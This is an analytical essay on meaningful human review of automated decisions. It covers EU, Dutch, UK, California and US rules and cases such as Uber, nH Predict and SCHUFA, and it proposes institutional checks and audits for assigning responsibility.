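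### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises its requirements: reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, have manageable workloads and hold genuine authority to override. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the guidance, warned that time constraints or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance helps organisations apply Article 22 and creates no new legal duties. The March 2025 draft is described in its own text as a tool, not a checklist, and gives most of its advice as questions for the organisation to answer.

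Several of these questions are about information, including whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they know which factors it takes into account, and whether they can correct or add to its data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that someone who doesn't understand how the algorithm reaches its results would have to redo the whole assessment to judge one. It suggests using a team when a decision requires both medical expertise and technical knowledge of the software. It also warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, so showing everything the algorithm used would not solve the problem.

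According to the draft, the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. The draft sets no minimum, because the right amount of time depends on the decision, but it includes questions about how long reviewers usually take and whether they have to complete a certain number of cases a day. An organisation with a daily quota would at least have to consider whether the quota leaves enough time for real review.

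The draft takes a more practical approach to authority than a rule that reviewers must be able to override decisions. In one example, a manager receives an automated email about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the manager has epistemic access but lacks causal power. The draft adds that reviewers should not suffer for going against the algorithm, although their employer should still be able to check the quality of their work.

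Organisational pressure can undermine a check that meets all these conditions. The Dutch authority imagines a company that assesses claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. These reviewers might have enough information, time and authority to approve a valid claim and still reject it. This is a problem with what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions", although it comes from the employer's instructions rather than the reviewers' own motives.

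The draft also notes that human review tends to have less influence when it comes late. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that provides data points from which a person draws a conclusion. In the first case, the decision has in effect been made by the time a person sees it. A thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful, which matters for the benefits office because its reviewers see only finished recommendations.

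### How the legal tests compare

NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. The benefits office would probably have to comply by the earlier date.

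Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14. The powers to override an output and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, since the Act regulates what people do, not what they want. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 refers to the system's output but not its input. In the case of the claimant with the missing certificate, a reviewer could interpret the recommendation perfectly and never learn that the certificate was missing from the software's input.

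In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions more freely if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which a benefits office often uses. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement.

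California's regulations are in force, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules governing it. A business whose reviewers don't meet the state's test of human involvement must notify people before using the technology for significant decisions and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

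No general US federal law sets a comparable test for private companies. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who use such systems, provide suitable human oversight and offer those affected a human review or appeal where appropriate. Adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt an agency from the policy, because software can still be a principal basis for a decision that an official signs.

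| Test | Information | Time | Authority | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and EU guidelines | Reviewer considers all relevant data | No explicit requirement | Authority and competence to change the decision | In force |
| Dutch guidance | Relevant facts beyond the algorithm's data, and a general grasp of how it works | Manageable workload, with no fixed minimum | Real freedom to override | Published guidance on Article 22 |
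| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding of the system's limits and output | No explicit requirement | Power to override an output and stop the system | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK law and ICO draft guidance | Attention to how far the decision depends on profiling | No explicit requirement in the Act | Reviewer can and does influence the outcome | Act in force, guidance in draft |
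| California regulations | Ability to interpret the output, and analysis of it with other relevant information | No explicit requirement | Authority to change the decision | In force, with compliance due by January 2027 for existing users |
| US federal memorandum | Training for those who use the system | No minimum for reviewing a case | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | In force for federal agencies |

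Only the Dutch guidance deals directly with reviewers' workload. The tests also differ in what happens when an organisation passes them. Under the GDPR, California's regulations and UK law, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules for automated decisions. If a regulator wrongly accepts a weak check, the claimant therefore loses those protections too. The AI Act and the US memorandum avoid this problem because they make human oversight one of the organisation's duties, and the others still apply.

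### Uber's deactivated drivers

Regulators and courts have applied Article 22 to Uber, which can cut off a driver's income by deactivating an account. In 2020 a French human rights association complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 24 August 2026, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) announced the resulting fine of €824,990,000.

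The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of decision. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, an accusation that a driver might be able to answer by mentioning a closed road.

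Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers the automated decisions affected.

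The decision shows that ignoring Article 22 can be very expensive, but it gives little guidance on how good a human check has to be. If nobody reviewed the automated decisions, the authority did not have to ask whether a reviewer had enough information or time. Most organisations that employ reviewers, including the benefits office, would face the harder question of whether their check is meaningful.

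The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with that question in a separate case in April 2023. Drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud wanted to know how the company had reached its decisions. Uber replied that employees in a specialist risk team had assessed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on a review team to satisfy Article 22 therefore has to be able to show that the team's work can affect the result.

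The Dutch tax authority, which uses automated tools to select people for closer examination, has had similar difficulty showing that its checks are real. In advice from October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may select people this way without specific legislation, as long as they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a meaningful human assessment follows. In August 2025, it asked the tax authority for a plan to test its tools against these conditions, including that a selection should have no significant consequences for a person until a human has meaningfully intervened (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

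In its response, the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) summarised the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it. An official who never examined the file is very different for a taxpayer from one who examined it carefully but kept no record, but a regulator may be unable to tell them apart. If the benefits office wants credit for its reviewers' work, it needs to record which documents they opened, what they asked the claimant and why they accepted or rejected the recommendation.

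## The case for putting the check on the institution

Good records would show that the benefits reviewers had opened the files, but not how many of the 200 wrong recommendations they had caught. Green (2021) writes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments that rely on human review have seldom asked for that evidence. He argues that people cannot reliably do what most oversight policies expect of them, and that an agency should therefore have to justify the software before using it.

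### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are passed or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies and court rulings on US risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

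Green finds a different weakness in each approach. Restricting decisions made solely by automated systems does little, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government work, and an agency without such a person can add a nominal one. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

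The policies on meaningful input try to fix these defects, but none of them defines the term. They generally call for a human who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information independently. Judges can already override the algorithm. On the other two requirements, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more and automation bias persisted after training.

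Green's review is stronger evidence about policies than about reviewers. He relied on existing studies for what people can do, many of them about laypeople in laboratory tasks or about American judges. He also cites a study of the child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. It seems safer to conclude that an agency should not assume its reviewers will catch errors than to conclude that reviewers never do. Green calls it an open empirical question how far better training and design could improve oversight, though he doubts they could fix it.

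### How a human check can legitimise bad software

Green's other complaint is that a weak human check makes people less likely to question the software. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this approach. The scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough, and whether an algorithm should affect a prison sentence at all.

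Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

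Elish described how blame falls on the operator after an accident. Green adds that promising a human check helps an agency before then, when it wants people to accept the system. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its job-seeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare such language to a polluter's greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the human in a decision system has, and whether there is evidence of it.

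Suppose the benefits reviewers catch half of the wrong recommendations. A hundred people would still wrongly lose their payments each week, and the office could get the same result without reviewers by halving the software's error rate. But a minister who has heard that a person checks every case may never ask why one recommendation in ten is wrong.

Green also argues that if a system is unjust no matter how accurate it is, even perfect reviewers would do harm by making it harder to oppose. This is a good reason to ban such systems, but it hardly justifies a worse check on other systems.

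### What an agency would have to show

Green proposes that an agency write a justification before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He would rule out some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, because they cross a "red line". For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can make most or all of the decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

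The agency would have to test people and software together, not just show that the software is accurate on its own. It would test first with laypeople, because such experiments are quick, and then with the practitioners who would use the system. It would also need a plan for monitoring them afterwards, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. Green found no policy that required such joint tests before deployment. The benefits office could run one fairly cheaply by giving its reviewers a few hundred old files whose correct outcomes it already knows and comparing their decisions with and without the software's recommendations.

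The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology, which the council discusses at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could adapt their procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to the comments.

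After a wrong stop, an ombudsman could then ask why the agency's leaders adopted software with a 10 per cent error rate, as well as why a particular reviewer clicked "approve". Green would still hold reviewers accountable, but he thinks leaders should not be able to blame staff for failing at a task if the leaders had no evidence that anyone could do it.

### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux also looks to institutions for the solution. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes his work as shifting attention from the individual reviewer to the competence, information and incentives around that person. Laux borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can trust a government more readily because elections, courts and limits on power protect them if it proves untrustworthy.

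Laux applies this idea to everyone who oversees an AI system, including reviewers, auditors and appeal panels. Any of them may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He therefore proposes six principles: institutions should justify their oversight arrangements, rotate overseers, have groups make some decisions, limit the power of any one body, let people challenge decisions through courts or appeals, and be transparent.

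These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over with the prospect of repeat business, but it also removes them just as they have learned how the system works. Group decisions don't always help. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems. Laux suggests that this might guard against one person's bad incentives, but that better judgement would require a third person. In the benefits office, even three reviewers would make the same mistake if they all read a summary that left out the medical certificate.

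Laux broadly supports Green's demand for evidence, but sees a difficulty in it because people disagree about what makes a decision fair. An agency could report that its reviewers had passed a fairness test without mentioning that it had chosen a contested definition of fairness. Safety systems are an easier case, since everyone can agree that fewer deaths is a good result. So are wrongly stopped benefits, at least where the eligibility rules are clear.

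### Deciding what the human is for

A test of reviewers also has to measure how well they perform the role they were given. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles that a human in an automated system might have. In the most familiar, the corrective role, the person fixes errors, adjusts a general rule to an unusual situation or counteracts bias. Other roles include keeping the system running when it fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing the process down, helping people deal with the system, and being accountable for the result.

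These roles require different things. A reviewer who corrects errors needs the claimant's records and enough time to read them, while one who protects the claimant's dignity probably has to speak to her. An office that wants a reviewer to slow the process down should not set that person a daily quota. An office deliberately creates a moral crumple zone if it employs a reviewer only so that somebody is accountable and gives that person no means to correct anything.

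Many laws require human involvement without specifying the person's role, often on the assumption that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of carelessly adding a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports this by analysing how such arrangements fail, often for reasons outside the human's control. It also criticises UK and EU law for focusing on arrangements that may not achieve their aims.

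Green's evidence is mostly about whether people correct algorithms well, so his argument applies less clearly to reviewers' other roles. A reviewer who catches few errors might still give a claimant reasons she can dispute or a hearing she values. But an agency that keeps reviewers for these purposes should say so, and should not count them as protection against wrong decisions.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

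The EDPS takes a similar view. Its 2025 report lists twelve assumptions behind human oversight that it considers flawed. Two concern the technology, seven how people and systems interact, and three how people behave.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | Real conditions vary more than designers foresee |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Many systems cannot recognise their own limits |
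| Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation frames the choice |
| Supervised decisions are not automated | The supervisor may simply accept the output |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
| People and machines work better together | Each can aggravate the other's weaknesses |
| Operators have the means to override | Screens and controls may be inadequate |
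| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A clear explanation can make a wrong output convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Subtle errors escape even trained staff |
| Operators know what to do | Their employer may have given them no clear procedure |
| Operators are able to do it | They may not be ready to take over when it matters |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Targets may reward something else |

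Individual reviewers can do little about most of these problems, which are for the provider or the deployer to fix. The EDPS illustrates the assumption that oversight can make up for defects with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. IBM relied on doctors to catch the system's errors, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS worries that organisations that rely on reviewers in this way will test their systems less thoroughly.

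The list shows how oversight can fail but does not measure how often it does. The EDPS still wants reviewers as one safeguard among several, along with rigorous testing before deployment.

### The Joint Committee and duties for providers

Green puts most of the burden on the agency, which may know little about how the vendor built the software. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, wants to extend the burden to the vendor. In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee concludes that UK law applies to AI mainly when an organisation puts it to use, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. The report's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, calls for legal duties on everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI, based on each organisation's role and the seriousness of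 the risk.

Developers would also have to give deployers enough information to make their own checks, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. In the benefits office, the vendor would presumably have to disclose that its summaries leave out medical certificates. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need advance approval. A single independent body would test them, order unacceptable ones off the market and provide remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs.

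The committee says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. In Crick's summary of its test, the reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government who was writing personally, would also require that the reviewer have the authority and time to act on that view.

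Not everyone agrees that the UK needs a new law. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator covering every sector might lack specialist knowledge of areas such as healthcare. The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply but made no commitments by then, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

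### Letting the software decide, with a right of appeal

An institution that has tested its software thoroughly may not need a reviewer for every case. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that the law should usually give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, and he rejects a general right to have a human decide. An agency could also offer appeals to a human, so that software makes routine decisions and people hear disputed ones.

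Green's scheme allows for something similar where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Ending a payment on a child's eighteenth birthday is a good candidate. Deciding whether an illness prevents someone from working takes too much discretion, because two people with the same diagnosis can differ a great deal.

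However, appeals help only the people who make them. Green objects that the right to human intervention puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the Joint Committee found evidence that people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision about them or that they can challenge it.

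Suppose the benefits office stopped all 2,000 payments without review, and a tenth of the 200 people wrongly affected appealed and won. The other 180 would remain without their money. If the office measured errors by counting successful appeals, it would put its error rate at 1 per cent instead of 10, and the system would seem well tested when it was not.

The office could reduce these problems by telling every claimant why the payment is about to stop and continuing to pay until any appeal is over. It could also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions and reopen similar cases whenever an appeal revealed a fault in the software. With these safeguards, leaving simple and reversible decisions to software looks reasonable. A wrongful arrest is different because an appeal cannot undo the detention.

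### Whether institutions check any better

An institution can approve a bad system as thoughtlessly as a reviewer can approve a bad recommendation. Under Green's proposal, the agency writes the justification for software it already wants, and a city council may have no member who can tell a good experiment from a poor one.

Two of the EDPS's examples support this worry. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked in practice. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the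 notices without proper review because, as the EDPS describes it, management valued the number of notices over their accuracy. Giving the check to the institution would have put those same managers in charge of it.

The best reply is that Green's proposal lets an outside body refuse permission, so the agency cannot approve itself. The published justification also gives courts, journalists and claimants specific claims to test. Because someone has to put forward those claims, leaders will find it harder to say later that nobody was responsible for the decision. This reply depends on the outside body having some expertise and real power, which Ofqual's advisers lacked. It also works much better for governments than for companies, because city councils do not vote on insurers' software. Prior approval by a regulator, as the Joint Committee recommends, would cover both.

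A mistake by the approving body also has larger consequences than a reviewer's mistake, because it affects every case the software handles. But if the body finds a fault before deployment, such as the missing certificates, the fault can be fixed before it affects any claimant.

Evidence gathered before deployment can also go out of date. Reviewers in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and they may be more careful than they would be in the sixth month of the job. The vendor may update the software, or the office may begin to use it on a different group of claimants. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk assessments changed over time, which is one reason he wants monitoring to continue after approval. An approving body could go further and make its permission expire after a fixed period or a major update, so that the agency must show again that the check works under the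 conditions its reviewers face.

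## Whether one answerable person can be found

An approving body needs to know whom to ask for new evidence, and a claimant whose payment has stopped needs to know whom to ask for an explanation. Elish, Sterz and colleagues, and Green disagree about who that should be, but all assume that somebody can work out who controlled what. Two arguments from philosophy suggest that this may be impossible.

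### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which Bovens discusses, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was dissatisfied with the two usual answers, which resemble Bovens's hierarchical and collective approaches. When a minister takes responsibility for everything, the gesture often has no consequences for the minister and discourages anyone from examining the role of subordinates. When everyone shares the responsibility equally, people who opposed the decision get the same blame as those who pushed it through.

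Thompson replies that an official is responsible for a harm if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act out of ignorance or under compulsion. The official is still responsible even if many colleagues are responsible too.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write programs using components from other companies, and the most visible cause of a failure may be far from the decision that mattered. She described three further obstacles: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer itself, and software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability. She did not conclude that nobody is accountable. She wanted clear standards of care, to distinguish negligence from unavoidable faults, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defective consumer software.

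Thompson's reply works less well when every contribution looks reasonable. Suppose the benefits office's vendor left medical certificates out of its summaries because it expected reviewers to open the full file, while the office told reviewers to work from the summaries because it assumed the summaries contained everything relevant. The person to ask is whoever was assigned to check that the two arrangements fitted together. If nobody was, the manager who could have assigned someone should explain why they didn't.

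### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) is more radical, because it would apply even if only one person were involved. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know what the machine will do and control it. Matthias argued that nobody has enough knowledge or control when a machine learns, since its behaviour depends on what it has learned and can't be fully predicted. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that it cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some harms.

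The main reply is that people can foresee that a system will fail without foreseeing each failure. The benefits office cannot know in advance which of its 2,000 recommendations are wrong, but it can learn by testing that about one in ten will be. A manager who then uses the software without a working check has made an ordinary choice with foreseeable results, and using it without measuring the error rate is also a decision that somebody made.

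This reply does not cover a rare failure that competent testing would have missed. Matthias may well be right that nobody deserves blame for such a failure. The office could still owe the claimant an explanation and her money, because neither duty depends on anyone's guilt. His argument also doesn't apply to much of the software that people complain about. Horizon, for example, did not learn, and engineers could find and record its faults.

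### How an audit traces the role

An auditor can look for the answerable role by taking one real decision, preferably one that turned out to be wrong, and following it backwards from the letter that the person received. For each step, the auditor notes the date, the version of the software and the evidence, and records:

- who set the threshold, meaning the score or rule at which the software recommends action
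- who supplied the score
- who could have changed the outcome before it took effect
- who signed the decision.

The organisation chart shows who is officially responsible, and the auditor compares it with other records. System permissions show who can edit a case, reject a recommendation or change the threshold. Contracts show whether the deployer may change a setting itself or has to ask the vendor. Logs show who has actually used these powers. If the manager in charge of the threshold has never opened the settings page, they may not know what the threshold is.

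Interviews can reveal arrangements that nobody wrote down. An auditor might ask reviewers to describe the last time they disagreed with the software, whom they had to tell and what happened to the case. A specific case is harder to embellish than a general assurance that staff are free to disagree. Ideally, the auditor should interview staff without managers in the room and ask people at several levels the same questions. Staff have reasons to play down their own part, so the auditor should check their answers against the logs.

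Sometimes the named person is not the person with the power. The auditor should then record both posts, the power the named person lacks, the document or log that shows this, and roughly how many decisions it affects. The organisation can either give the named person the missing power or name the person who already has it. Until it does, it should not treat the named person's signature as proof of control.

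For the woman whose payment the benefits office wrongly stopped, the trace might look like this:

| Question | Organisation chart | Permissions, contract and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold? | Programme manager | The vendor, at its default value, which the office can change on request but never has |
| Who supplied the score? | The vendor's software | The vendor's software, using records without medical certificates |
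| Who could change the outcome? | Reviewer | Reviewer, but only with the programme manager's approval |
| Who signed? | Reviewer | Reviewer in the log, agency head on the letter |

The reviewer here is the named person, but the programme manager has more power. The manager could have asked for a different threshold and can block any rejection, so the manager should answer for the threshold and for any blocked rejection. The reviewer should answer for whether they examined the file and asked to reject the recommendation. The claimant should not have to work out who was responsible for what. The holder of one post should have to explain the decision to her and put it right, and the office can work out each person's contribution internally.

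A single case may be unusual, so the auditor should trace several, including one that a reviewer rejected and one that a claimant won on appeal. These traces show only who had the power to catch an error. To find out how often reviewers catch errors, the auditor must test their performance.

### nH Predict and the doctor who signs

A dispute over American health insurance shows how far the official answer can differ from the staff's account. Medicare is the US government's insurance for older people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated it in a 2023 series, reproduced on The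 Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

A case manager enters the diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software compares the patient with a database of six million others. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated a stay of 17 days. Experts told Ross and Herman that such a projection reflects an average, so sicker patients could lose their cover too early. It also reflects why earlier patients left, and some left because they could not pay. No one could have predicted the exact figure for this man, but these errors were foreseeable, so Matthias's responsibility gap does little to excuse the company.

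UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of who decides. About 2,000 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, deal with patients and facilities. They are licensed professionals, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. nH Predict helps them set the date for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, although the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Only the medical directors can issue a denial. The company says that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

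If this is right, the medical director should answer for the decision, because the director signed it and could have changed the outcome.

Former employees gave Ross and Herman a different account. Internal documents showed that in 2022 case managers had a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the days the software projected. For 2023 the company cut this to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software projected 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay for no more than 101. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, lost her job for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. The company replied that the target was one of several measures and did not govern any individual patient's care.

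In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old woman, Frances Walter, no longer qualified for nursing home care. A federal judge later ruled that her insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Her case shows that a doctor with the authority to decide may use the software's figure as a reason, but it does not refute what UnitedHealth says about its own plans, because Walter belonged to another company's plan and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth. In 2021, naviHealth staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of this complaint and that it trains its physicians to read all the documents.

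The two accounts differ on whether a coordinator can approve a longer stay. UnitedHealth says coordinators can, whereas Lynch and others said most of their requests for one were denied, which suggests they needed approval. The system's permissions, and logs of who approved stays beyond the predicted date, should settle this. Both accounts could also be accurate, but for different years.

If the former employees are right, the medical director is answerable for each denial but not for the pattern across them. The executives who set the target influenced thousands of stays without deciding any one patient's case, so they should explain why they turned a prediction into a goal.

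### What the court has to decide

The estate of Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken had broken his leg and ankle, and the company stopped paying for his care. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement and that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate".

This widely quoted figure is easy to misread. The complaint bases it on an allegation that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before a judge, so it leaves out patients who never appealed. It also measures denials that doctors formally made, not the accuracy of predicted stays. The complaint's claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal comes from a study of a different type of insurance. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial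 Lawsuit Isn’t New* reports that about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals to authorise care in advance were appealed in 2023, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That record is still worrying, but it can't be converted into an error rate for the software.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but the contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can examine whether the company kept this promise without deciding how much care each patient needed. The remaining dispute is largely about who decided. The plaintiffs argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for insurance because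 they did not get the human review they had been promised.

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the evidence to whether nH Predict had taken the place of physicians, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, goes much further. The company must identify the people who designed and approved nH Predict, and hand over documents on whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records about the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and name the members of its internal AI Review Board. The company had named only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims, which the court found insufficient. The case illustrates the problem of many hands, since UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending cover.

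The court did not require the source code or the underlying data. That seems reasonable for this dispute, since the code could show how the software reached 17 days but not whether a doctor felt bound by it.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies that nH Predict replaced doctors and denies the paragraph about the 1 per cent target. That paragraph also contains allegations about discipline and limits on employees' discretion, so it is unclear from the denial which part the company disputes. In 2023 the company's spokesperson described the target's purpose without denying that the target existed.

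No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members, and requires the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have changed. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose other changes, and Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order from 18 September.

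### When another company supplies the score

naviHealth belongs to the insurer it works for, so UnitedHealth can hardly argue that an outsider made the decision. When the score comes from a separate company, each side can point to the other. Two courts have had to deal with this.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

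In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, the agency that produced it, and the lender could not give one.

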